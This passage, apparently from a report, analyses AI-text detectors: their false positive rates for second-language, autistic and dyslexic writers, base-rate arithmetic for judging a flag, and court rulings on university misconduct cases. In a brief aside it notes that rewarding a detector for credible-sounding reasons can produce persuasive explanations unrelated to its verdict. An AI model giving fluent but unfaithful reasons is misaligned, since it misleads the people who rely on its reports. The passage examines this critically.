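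Most of the 16 detectors scored learners' essays as more machine-like, but the effect was usually small. In four detectors, it was both statistically significant and a substantial part of their errors. None of those four was good at telling human essays from machine ones, with AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.81. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16 with an AUROC of 0.99, scored learners and other students almost identically. The more accurate detectors tended to show less bias.

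Results for learners differed by race, which the averages did not show. Seven detectors flagged the essays of non-White learners significantly more often than the rest of the collection, but only one did so for White learners. The contrast may be weaker than seven to one suggests, because the sample had 9,443 non-White learners and only 1,221 White ones, and a gap has to be bigger to reach significance in a smaller group. Most detectors also flagged Asian and Pacific Islander students more often than others, and Black students less often.

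None of these tests gives a separate false positive rate for second-language writers with the current versions of Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram, the products institutions mostly use. The closest evidence is indirect. Isley and colleagues studied admissions essays and found that GPTZero and Pangram, at their strictest settings, flagged on average fewer than 1% of applicants from before ChatGPT. In later years the detectors flagged international applicants far more often than domestic ones, especially among applicants under 24. Isley and colleagues read this as a real difference in AI use. Because so few earlier applicants were flagged, false positives alone could produce a large gap only if international applicants were a very small part of the earlier pool.

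### Why training data can remove a bias that perplexity keeps

A perplexity test gives each essay a single score, so it cannot tell a learner's plain wording from a machine's if both get the same score. Al Ali and colleagues used a small Llama model to measure the log perplexity of Liang and colleagues' essays. The TOEFL essays averaged 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.39, and the American essays averaged 2.99 with a standard deviation of 0.44. If both sets follow a bell curve, a test that flags everything below 2.1 would wrongly flag about 15% of the TOEFL essays and 2% of the American ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.7 would reduce the TOEFL rate to 2%, but the test would then miss every machine essay that scores between 1.7 and 2.1.

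A trained classifier weighs many features. If its training set includes thousands of learners' essays labeled "human", it makes errors when it treats simple vocabulary as a sign of a machine. Training then shifts weight from that feature to others that distinguish learners from machines. This is hard-negative mining applied to a particular group of writers, and it probably explains the ETS result, but it protects only the kinds of learner in the training set.

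*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) gives reason to doubt that training can go so far. It argues that trained classifiers mostly pick up how typical a text is, the same signal that probability tests use. In 18 of 20 settings, a simple classifier attached to a language model with no training in detection did at least as well as Binoculars. If a detector relies on typicality to catch machine text, training it to ignore typicality would make it worse at detection. Al Ali and colleagues' results point the other way. Within human texts and within machine texts, their detectors' scores correlated only weakly with perplexity, no stronger than 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Both findings could be true, since text that a large classifier treats as typical need not be predictable to a small Llama model.

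Watermark tests avoid the problem because, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* notes, their false positive rate does not depend on how a person writes.

### Languages other than English

The low-perplexity explanation fails in Czech. Al Ali and colleagues compared essays by 450 learners of Czech with essays of similar length by native schoolchildren, and the learners' essays had higher log perplexity, 3.48 against 3.19. Learners' small vocabulary makes their text easier to predict, but their grammar and spelling mistakes make it harder. Mistakes probably have more effect in Czech than in English because Czech words have many endings to get wrong. Perplexity fell as learners became more advanced, so a perplexity test would be more likely to flag advanced learners than beginners.

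The table shows the percentage of human essays each detector wrongly flagged. Al Ali and colleagues built the first two detectors. Plagramme checked only 100 essays from each of the larger groups.

| Detector | Learners | Native schoolchildren | Advanced learners | Native students aged 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 8.7 | 6.2 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Neural classifier | 32.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
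| Plagramme | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

No detector was consistently more likely to wrongly flag non-native writers' work. The advanced groups had only 29 essays each, so Plagramme's 3.5% represents one essay. The kind of text mattered more than the writer's first language. The word-frequency classifier wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT's release.

The first version of the neural classifier seemed biased against the learners, flagging 47.6% of their essays and 28.4% of the schoolchildren's. Al Ali and colleagues then noticed that the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character that the classifier had learned to associate with human text. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the classifier's error rate on the schoolchildren's essays rose to 57.6%, higher than its rate on the learners'. Differences in how files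 were prepared can therefore make a classifier look biased against a group of writers.

Evidence for most other languages is thin. Kirichenko reviewed 73 papers on detection and found none that measured false positives on both formal and translated Russian prose. In one of those papers, a detector was right only 62% of the time on machine-translated Russian, compared with 99% on text that a model had written freely. Verdicts are therefore close to guesswork when a person writes in one language and submits a machine translation in another.

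### Editors, grammar checkers and AI polishing

Professional editing makes a second-language text more like a native speaker's without changing its author or content. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used this to isolate the effect of wording. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native authors, each with a version corrected by a human editor. The company's rules allowed AI tools only for catching mechanical errors. The table shows the share of manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 that six of the 13 freely available detectors flagged as machine-written at their default settings.

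| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (a plain probability test) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa classifier from 2019 | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE (a trained classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These figures by themselves do not show a bias against non-native authors, because the collection has no manuscripts by native speakers. Plain probability tests might flag nearly all academic prose. If non-native wording caused the errors, editing should have reduced them. It did for MAGE, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged more manuscripts after editing, perhaps because the editors had removed mistakes that made the text harder to predict. Binoculars, also a probability method, almost never made an error before or after editing.

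AI polishing is riskier for the writer than human editing. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, summarise a study of letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors judged 97% to 100% of the original letters human, but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had improved their readability. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), defending their group's study in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, add that the rate was about the same for American authors and for authors from three Asian countries. Du and Koga object that an American address is a poor sign of a native speaker, so the study may have mixed native and non-native speakers.

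Even if detectors flag AI-polished text at the same rate for every group, the results can be unequal, because some writers need the polish more. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* cites research that international students in the UK use AI tools mainly to overcome language barriers and meet unfamiliar academic conventions. It also describes a student who told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. In 2023, ChatGPT's rewording protected Liang and colleagues' TOEFL writers from perplexity-based detectors, but the same kind of help now sets off detectors that recognise a chatbot's style, so a writer who followed the advice the 2023 result seemed to imply would be worse off today.

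Ordinary grammar checkers are harder to assess because products such as Grammarly now do everything from correcting commas to rewriting whole paragraphs, and none of these studies measured the lighter functions separately.

### Autistic and dyslexic writers

Since 2023, autistic writers have reported being falsely accused of using AI. They include a professor accused of using it to write emails and a student who thought their formulaic style was to blame. Two researchers who ran their own writing through several popular detectors found far more false positives than the vendors advertised, and suspected that their neurodivergence played a part. Chambers and Kelley ran what they describe as the first formal test of these claims.

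Researchers collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, one per author, from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 classifier flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums as machine-written and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for length, perplexity and other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds were 50% higher.

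The difference amounts to four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts, and it is unlikely to be chance. It is unclear whether current detectors would show the same gap, because the classifier is seven years old and was built to catch a model that nobody now uses for essays. Reddit posts are also informal, and those from recent years might include AI text. Some writers in each group surely belonged in the other, and Chambers and Kelley think this mixing made the measured gap smaller than the true one. Low perplexity, the usual explanation for such errors, does not fit, because the posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity than the others.

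There is almost no evidence on dyslexic writers. The closest study, *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), includes about 7,400 American school essays labelled by whether the student had a disability of any kind. All three researchers work for Superhuman, the company that owns Grammarly, which sells a detector. Of the four open detectors they tested, two performed similarly on essays by students with and without disabilities, one did worse on disabled students' essays, and one did better. The paper's measures are not false positive rates, and it does not define them clearly enough to convert them into such rates.

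The effect of dyslexia on a detector's results therefore has to be inferred. Misspellings should raise perplexity, as they did in the Czech essays, which would make an uncorrected draft look more human. But dyslexic students are also likely to rely on software that corrects their writing, and if it rewrites sentences, the result would resemble the polished letters that detectors often flagged.

### Whether human readers share the bias

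Readers tend to react to the style of a text more than to facts about its author. In an experiment in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), participants judged profiles of freelancers presented as East Asian or White American. They suspected the East Asian profiles of AI use somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant after controlling for writing style, which had a strong effect. Participants who suspected AI use rated the work lower and were less likely to hire the freelancer. Readers without prejudice about nationality could still suspect second-language writers more often, if those writers more often use a style that arouses suspicion.

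Stowe and colleagues had three expert annotators judge a sample of the American school essays, mixed with continuations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The annotators' accuracy was between 45% and 53%, no better than guessing, and none showed a significant bias by language, race, gender or income. One annotator called native speakers' essays machine-written 13 percentage points more often than learners' essays. But each annotator may have seen as few as 25 human essays from a given group, so even a 20-point gap might not be statistically significant.

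Few experiments on teachers are designed in a way that could reveal a bias against non-native writers. In *Identifying Whether a Short Essay was written by a University Student*, Saarna (2024) tested whether 47 instructors, all with experience of teaching English to Japanese speakers, could tell students' essays from ChatGPT's. Because the test included no essays by native speakers, it could measure how often teachers misjudge learners' essays, but not whether they misjudge them more often than native speakers' essays. Milička and colleagues describe a study of novice and experienced teachers that also used only learners' essays.

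Accusations in schools may be unequal for reasons mostly unrelated to software. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said somebody had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers said so twice as often as white or Latino ones. Nobody checked these reports against what happened. In Stowe and colleagues' tests, most detectors were less likely to flag Black students' essays than other students'. If the survey is right, teachers' own suspicions are therefore a more likely cause of the disparity than detectors of that kind.

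## From a detector score to proof about one text

An error rate describes how a detector performs over many texts, but anyone deciding about one flagged essay needs to know the chance that a machine wrote it. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, warn that people in education often confuse the two, assuming that a 1% false positive rate means a flag is right 99% of the time.

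### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Suppose a university uses a detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The share of the detector's flags that are correct depends on what share of the essays are machine-written.

| Base rate | Machine-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
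| 1% | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The detector works equally well in both rows. But at a base rate of 1%, there are so few machine-written essays that the false flags on the 9,900 human essays outnumber the correct flags.

The likelihood ratio measures what the detector contributes, separately from the base rate. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.90/0.01 = 90. A flag is 90 times as probable if a machine wrote the essay as if a person did. To use the ratio, express the base rate as odds and multiply:

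odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

At a base rate of 10%, the odds that a text is machine-written are 1 to 9 before the detector flags it. A flag multiplies these odds by 90, which makes them 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 90 to 99, a probability of 48%.

The ratio changes with both error rates. If a humanizer halves the detection rate, the ratio falls to 45. If instead the detector wrongly flags 10% of essays by writers like the accused student, it falls to 9. Wheeler (2026), in *Pangram is good*, argues that the false positive rate is easier to estimate than the detection rate. Human writing from before ChatGPT is plentiful, but nobody knows which models and prompts today's students use.

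A university knows what share of essays its detector flags, and that share limits what proportion of the flags can be false. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% will on average wrongly flag at most one essay in every 100 it reads. If it flags 20 in every 100, about 19 or more of those flags must be correct. Bassett and colleagues argue that nobody can know how likely a flag is to be right, because nobody knows what share of essays in a real class are machine-written, but this calculation doesn't require that figure.

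The maximum share of flags that could be false can vary widely, even within one professor's course. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle (2026) used the detector Pangram to score about 50 reading responses from each of several terms. Pangram labelled 42% of the autumn 2025 sample "AI" or "Mixed". In spring 2026, after Reagle told students that Pangram would check every response, it labelled 6% that way. If Pangram's false positive rate on this work is 1%, at most about one flag in 42 was false in the autumn, but as many as one in six could have been false in the spring. A warning that deters cheating therefore makes each remaining flag weaker evidence that a student used AI.

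### Why "98% AI" is not a 98% chance of guilt

According to Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a score of "98% AI" could be the share of a text that looks machine-written, a rank within some reference collection, or a raw model score that the vendor has rescaled to look like a probability.

Even if the score is a real probability, it depends on the base rate, which is the share of machine-written texts in the collection used to adjust the scores. Suppose a vendor used a collection that was half human and half machine, and 98% of the texts scoring 98 were machine-written. In that collection, a score of 98 raises the odds that a text is machine-written from 1 to 1 to 49 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 49. In a class where 10% of essays are machine-written, an essay with the same score has an 84% probability of being machine-written. In a class where 1% are, the probability is 33%.

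Schnell also separates four claims that people tend to confuse: the text resembles machine writing, a machine produced it, this student used the machine, and the student broke the rules. A detector can support the first two. The last two need evidence about what the student did and what the course allowed.

The last step can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose a course lets students polish their own drafts with a chatbot, a fifth of the honest students do so, and the detector flags half of the polished essays. The detector then flags about 11% of honest students, and the likelihood ratio for rule-breaking is about 8. The ratio is still 90 for essays that nobody polished. The assumed flag rate of one half is within the range that Karr and colleagues measured for heavier rewriting.

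### What a clean test can show

If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of human texts, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent human texts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual 95% upper limit on *p*, which is close to 3/*n*. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, so its limit is 0.6%.

But if Pangram always gave the same result for all five passages by each of the 99 authors, the test would contain only 99 independent cases, and the limit would rise to 3%. The right figure is somewhere between the two. With Pangram's 90% detection rate on the style imitations, the likelihood ratio would be at least 150 at the lower limit and at least 30 at the higher one. At a base rate of 10%, the probability that a flagged text was machine-written would then be at least 94% or at least 77%, respectively.

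Reagle's sample was smaller but closer to the work a teacher has to judge. Pangram labelled all 278 responses from before ChatGPT's release as human, which puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at about 1.1%, or higher if some students wrote several of them. Bassett and colleagues doubt that old essays are a fair test, because students who read a lot of chatbot prose may now write like it. A university could check this with recent work that students wrote under supervision.

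### Repeated checks and clustered errors

A student might hand in 40 essays during a degree. If each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%. Requarth reports a similar calculation by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who started from Pangram's advertised rate of one error in 10,000. At that rate, 5% to 10% of students would be falsely flagged at least once if they each submitted 500 to 1,000 pieces of work in four years, counting every small exercise.

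Both calculations assume that a detector's errors on different essays are independent, but those errors depend partly on how a person writes. At the other extreme, an average rate of 1% could mean that the detector flags every essay by 1% of students and none by the rest, so those students would each get 40 false flags. This matters when a panel sees several flags against one student. The chance of five false flags in a row would be one in ten billion if errors were independent, but one in 100 if they all came from the student's style.

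Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses the total variation distance to show that a detector with a low average false positive rate can still wrongly flag most of what some students write. If a student's writing is within 0.05 of a model's by this distance, a detector that catches 90% of the model's texts must wrongly flag at least 85% of the student's. A detector could do this to about 59 students in 10,000 and still have an average false positive rate of 0.5%.

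Garland suggests that 5% to 20% of students at a diverse university may write this much like a model. That estimate relies on the errors of 2023 detectors. If the group were that large, the average false positive rate would be far higher than recent tests have found for detectors that catch most machine text. A smaller group could go unnoticed, so Garland proposes that universities measure false positives separately for different groups of students and kinds of assignment.

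The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied give some idea of how much errors cluster by applicant. If errors were independent, Pangram's worst yearly error rate of 2.8% per essay, counting "Mixed" labels, would have affected about 13% of applicants with five essays each. The actual figure was 11.9%, which suggests only mild clustering. But five essays per applicant is a small sample, and few applicants may write in the style that causes repeated errors.

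### When two pieces of evidence are really one

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If two detectors each have a ratio of 90 and make unrelated errors, a flag from both has a ratio of 8,100. But if the second detector also flags half of the human texts that the first wrongly flagged, and 95% of the machine texts that the first caught, its flag multiplies the ratio by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, to about 170.

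Early detectors shared many of their errors. In Liang and colleagues' 2023 test, 18 of the 91 essays by second-language writers were wrongly flagged by all seven detectors. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays on average, so if their errors had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most.

There is less evidence on current products. Karr and colleagues found that the scores of Pangram and GPTZero both rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, which suggests the two products could make the same mistakes. Their verdicts agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from before ChatGPT, so the study could not measure how often both wrongly flag the same human text, which a misconduct panel would need to know.

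Bassett and colleagues compare a set of agreeing detectors to a group of phrenologists. The comparison fits detectors that share all their errors, because their agreement adds no evidence. A second detector with a different design can add some evidence, but usually much less than you would expect from its own error rates.

A contrary result from a weak detector adds almost no evidence. OpenAI's withdrawn 2023 classifier left 74% of machine texts and 91% of human texts unflagged, so the likelihood ratio of a "not flagged" result is 0.74/0.91, or 0.81. If a good detector had already put the probability at 91%, this result would lower it to 89%. Neither a student nor an accuser shows much by finding a free tool whose result supports their side.

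A detector score can also influence a reader's judgment. Bassett and colleagues describe staff who see a high score and then search the essay for supposed AI habits, such as "in conclusion" or a list, while overlooking personal details that point the other way. The reader's suspicion then comes from the score, so treating it as separate evidence counts the score twice. A department can reduce this problem by having someone judge the essay before seeing the score, preferably mixed with essays that the detector did not flag.

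A reader who has not seen the score may still react to the same stock phrases as the software. Draft histories and conversations with the writer depend less on the finished wording. Schnell points out that a questioner can choose each question based on the last answer, whereas a detector can only analyze a fixed text.

### Standards of proof

Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning misconduct must be more likely than not. American law also has a stricter standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not define the two stricter standards as percentages, so the 75% and 95% in the table are illustrations. The table shows the lowest base rate at which one flag would meet each standard, for a detector that catches 90% of machine texts.

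| Standard of proof | Probability needed | Base rate needed if 1% of human texts are flagged | Base rate needed if 10% of human texts are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | over 50% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 3.2% | 25% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 17% | 68% |

Bassett and colleagues argue that detector scores can never make misconduct more likely than not, even when combined with style markers and changes from a student's earlier work. The arithmetic does not support a claim this strong. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 12% of UK undergraduates said they had at some point put AI text straight into assessed work. The share of essays containing such text is probably lower, but it could easily exceed 1.1%. If so, a flag from a detector whose false positive rate really was 1% would make it more likely than not that a machine wrote the essay.

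The calculation relies on a base rate that describes other students, a weakness that better software cannot fix. Before anyone looks at what an accused student did, the estimated probability that they cheated is higher in a class where many people cheat than in one where few do. A panel that finds this unfair will want evidence about the individual even when the calculated probability exceeds 50%.

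### What courts and forensic scientists ask of a method

Courts ask both what result a method gave and whether the method works. A proposed American rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would hold machine-generated evidence to the tests for expert witnesses when no expert testifies about it. According to Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, the party offering the evidence would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

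The rule is not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the responsible committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, which puts any version more than three years away. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association had called it redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover such analysis. So the dispute is partly over whether a new rule is needed, and less over whether machine evidence should have to be reliable.

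In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists advising the American president, reviewed forensic methods such as matching bullets to guns. It held that one well-designed study was not enough to establish a method, because others must be able to reproduce the result, according to a passage reproduced by Forensic Resources. It also wanted courts to hear both the measured error rate and its upper limit, which for firearms were 1 in 66 and 1 in 46. By that standard, an expert relying on Epoch AI's test would report no errors in 495 passages, with an upper limit of 0.6%, or 3% if each author counts once.

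Discussing the firearms figures, Kaye asks whether a false positive rate is enough to convey how much a positive finding proves. For text detectors it is not. In Tufts and colleagues' 2024 test, LogRank and Binoculars were both at a false positive rate of 1%, but a flag from LogRank had a likelihood ratio of 9 and a flag from Binoculars had a likelihood ratio of 58.

Commercial detectors meet some of these demands. Several outside groups have measured Pangram's error rates, but they tested older versions, and few tested it on coursework. Vendors also keep their methods secret, which makes it hard for an accused person to look for a flaw. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) concludes that it is difficult to argue that current detectors meet forensic requirements where somebody's liberty, livelihood or reputation is at stake.

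Requarth reports that Turnitin warns against using its tool as the sole basis for action against a student, and Pangram's 2024 technical report gives similar advice. Originality.ai's terms go further and forbid any use of its output that could have a legal or material effect on the person concerned, including educational decisions. A university that punished a student based on an Originality.ai score would breach those terms.

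Jabarian and Imas propose routine public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks, to keep error rates current. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* recommends that each institution publish the false positive rate it assumes and compare that rate with the number of essays it checks.

### Detectors that give reasons

If a detector gives reasons for its verdict, a teacher can check them against the text and a student can dispute them. A student can do little with a bare percentage. TELL, the detector built by Creo and Ranganath (2026) in *Show, Don't TELL*, marks passages in a text, labels each as a sign of human or machine writing, and explains why. In one example, it pointed out that a text contradicted itself by describing a file-sharing system as having two servers and then calling one of them the client.

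Creo and Ranganath built TELL by training an open language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write annotations in the right format. They then rewarded it when its labels matched the true source of a text and when another language model found its reasons credible. On 5,000 test texts, TELL caught 63.8% of the machine-written ones at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 59.0% for Fast-DetectGPT. A TELL flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 64.

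The evidence that TELL gives good reasons for its verdicts is weaker. Five language models, and no people, compared its explanations with comments by Russell and colleagues' expert readers, and they preferred TELL's 72% of the time. They may have done so because TELL's explanations were longer or because a language model wrote them. TELL was also rewarded in training for credible reasons, which can produce persuasive reasons that had little to do with the verdict.

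Creo and Ranganath acknowledge that explanations can anchor users to a wrong answer. In many of the failures they inspected, they found no specific sign of who had written the text. A detector that must always give reasons will give poor ones in such cases, so a panel should itself check each reason and not treat a fluent explanation as extra proof.

### Whether a score should count at all

Bassett and colleagues want universities to give detector scores no weight against students. They argue that no score can be conclusive, because a person could have written anything a model writes. That rules out certainty, but proof on the balance of probabilities does not require it. Their harder argument to answer is that a university usually has no way of finding out when it has wrongly punished a student, so it cannot learn its error rate from its own cases. An innocent student formally has nothing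 to prove, but feels pressure to produce drafts that nobody had asked for in advance.

Others would allow scores a limited role. Karr and colleagues call them weak evidence and say universities should consider them only together with drafting history. Aformeziem wants universities to stop using scores as primary evidence until independent researchers have validated the detectors.

The case for using detectors is that teachers will suspect students even without them, and hardly anyone measures how often those suspicions are wrong. For the German lecturers in Fiedler and Döpke's study, the likelihood ratio was only 1.6. If 10% of texts are machine-written, such a lecturer's suspicion raises the probability that a given text is machine-written to only 15%, compared with 91% for the detector in the worked example. A university can also test a detector on its own students' older work and adjust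 the threshold based on the results, which it can't easily do with a lecturer.

A lecturer suspects a few essays, but software can check every essay in the university, so even a low false positive rate can produce more accusations than lecturers' hunches would. People may also trust a percentage more than a colleague's impression. Humanizers let determined cheats escape, so the detector is left flagging careless cheats and innocent students.

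Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone knows the false positive rate for the kind of writer and assignment in question. If a university has tested the current version of the detector on comparable work by its own students, ignoring a flag discards better evidence than most lecturers' impressions. If it has only the vendor's average, the likelihood ratio might be 90 or 9, and the panel can't tell which.

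## Evidence in university misconduct cases

Universities must decide what to do about suspicious essays even if they have never tested their detector on their own students' work. Since 2023, courts have reviewed a small number of these decisions. American courts mostly ask whether the university followed its own rules and had a reasonable basis for its finding. German administrative courts weigh the evidence themselves but leave examiners some room for academic judgment. The table compares five disputes.

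| Dispute | What the detector contributed | What else the finding rested on | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelphi University, New York, January 2026 | A Turnitin score of 100% | The student's remark that he had used Grammarly | Finding annulled |
| University of Minnesota, February 2026 | A score that the panel did not rely on | Graders' judgment, irrelevant sources, missing citations, inconsistent testimony | Expulsion upheld |
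| Munich, November 2023 | A flag on 45% of the text, which prompted a review | Examiners' judgment, comparison with an earlier essay | Exclusion stood in interim proceedings |
| Munich, May 2024 | A flag on 71% of the text, which prompted a review | Examiners' judgment, contrasts between passages | Exclusion stood in interim proceedings |
| Dubai, October 2026 | Results whose reliability the student disputed | Court rulings that did not exist, false references | Dismissal upheld |

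In none of the five did a court accept a detector score as sufficient proof.

### The 100% score at Adelphi University

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. The professor gave it a zero and reported Newby because Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied that AI had written it but said he had used Grammarly. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and reported a 0% chance that AI had written it. The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

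The next day, the professor emailed Newby and advised replying that AI had not written the essay. The professor had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but the system seemed to treat accused students as responsible by default. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the Supreme Court of Nassau County, a trial court despite its name, annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. Its main reason was the professor's email, which undermined the charge that the whole case depended on. The court also found three procedural failures. Adelphi had not let Newby bring an adviser, although its code of conduct promised one. The officer had not considered the parents' detector results, although the code required a finding based on most of the relevant information. Newby's appeal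 went to the official who had made the original decision, so the court did not consider it meaningful.

The court did not decide who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. It faulted the officer for ignoring the parents' results, but that does not mean it accepted them. A more useful question was what Grammarly had done to the essay, since heavy rewriting could explain both a 100% score and an honest denial, but the ruling contains no finding on this.

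### The graders' judgment at the University of Minnesota

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, took a written qualifying exam in August 2024. The rules allowed class materials but banned AI tools. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that four graders suspected Yang had used AI, and the university brought the case before a hearing panel. The panel decided unanimously that he more likely than not had, and expelled him. It did not rely on the detector's AI-probability score that the university had submitted. Instead, it credited the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony.

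Experiments give little reason to accept a grader's ability to recognize AI writing without testing it. If one exam in ten involved AI, an exam suspected by a grader as accurate as Fiedler and Döpke's lecturers would have only a 15% chance of involving AI. For a grader as accurate as Russell and colleagues' experts, the chance would be 63%. The Minnesota panel heard that the graders were familiar with AI writing, but that does not show how often they were wrong. Four graders on one committee also do not provide four independent opinions if they discussed their suspicions.

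The graders had information that readers in those experiments lacked. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a law firm's summary of a related lawsuit, the graders compared Yang's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions and found near-identical examples and phrasing, and several exact matches. They also thought his answers differed from his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered.

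An exact match with ChatGPT's output can be strong evidence, depending on how often honest answers match it too. On a health economics exam, ChatGPT and a well-prepared student would both use the standard examples. A committee can check this by comparing ChatGPT's output with other candidates' answers, or with answers from years before ChatGPT. The match is hard to explain innocently if nobody else's answers come close, but it means little if several do.

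Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing to challenge the university's evidence. The chair stopped this because the panel "does not create new evidence" at hearings. The rule is reasonable, but it is fair only if the student can run the same comparison beforehand, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next and the university could choose which ones to show.

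Repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony are weaker evidence of who wrote an exam, because an innocent student may also contradict himself when he faces expulsion and, as Yang did, the loss of his right to stay in the country.

The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on February 2, 2026, holding that substantial evidence supported the panel's finding. It did not decide for itself whether Yang had used AI. A federal judge had dismissed a separate suit in October 2025, noting that courts should intervene in academic discipline only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" circumstances. Both the Minnesota and New York courts deferred to universities, and differences in procedure do much to explain their opposite results. Yang had an advocate, months of notice, a hearing where he could question witnesses, and an appeal to a different official, while Newby had only notice.

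### Prima facie proof in German courts

German courts often decide cheating cases by *Anscheinsbeweis*, or prima facie proof. In her presentation *KI in Prüfungen* (2026), the education lawyer Sibylle Schwarz quotes the Federal Administrative Court's 2025 statement of the two conditions for this kind of proof. The facts must fit a typical pattern that, from general experience, allows the conclusion that the student cheated. In addition, no facts of the particular case may make an atypical course of events seriously possible.

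The burden of proof stays with the university, but once the university has established the typical pattern, the student has to present facts that make another explanation a serious possibility. Pointing out that another explanation is possible is not enough. If the university fails to establish the pattern, it has to prove the cheating in the ordinary way, and it loses if doubt remains, as a higher administrative court in Lower Saxony held in 2024.

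The method suits copied answers better than suspected AI writing. Schwarz also cites a 1984 decision about an exam that matched the examiners' confidential model answer, partly word for word and otherwise in its structure and reasoning. Almost nobody writes such an answer without having seen the model, so experience justifies concluding that the student had seen it. When an essay has typical features of AI writing, the strength of that evidence depends on how rare those features are in human essays, which examiners seldom know.

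A 2023 court case in Munich concerned an applicant to a master's programme at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), which required an essay in English. Software marked 45% of the applicant's essay as very probably AI-written. Two examiners then found that it had a tight structure, short and dense sentences, and polished English with no spelling or punctuation errors, all unusual among the applicants. The applicant's essay from the previous year had a simpler vocabulary and was repetitive. TUM also had ChatGPT write on the same topic, and the court accepted that the result showed available software could produce a comparable essay.

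In *Kein Zugang zu Masterstudium* (2023), the Munich administrative court held that this met the first condition. It did not decide whether the software was reliable, because TUM had used the score only as a lead and relied on the examiners.

The applicant then had to explain the essay's quality, but gave no facts that satisfied the court. The file showed an excellent bachelor's grade and five months at an American university. The court thought these could explain an essay at the top of the normal range, but not one that stood out so far from the others. It said that extensive academic work or special experience in academic writing might have helped. The applicant had also not explained the improvement since the previous year. The stay in America could not explain it, because it ended in December 2021 and the weaker essay dates from May 2022. However, the first application had failed, which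 gave the applicant a good reason to work harder on the second or to pay for an editor.

In the 2024 Munich case, the software marked 71% of the essay, and the examiners relied on differences within it. According to *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (2024), the marked passages were logical, dense and free of errors, while the unmarked ones contained mistakes such as "united Kingdom" and phrases that sounded like translated German. The applicant also introduced the same abbreviations several times, as if the text came from separate queries.

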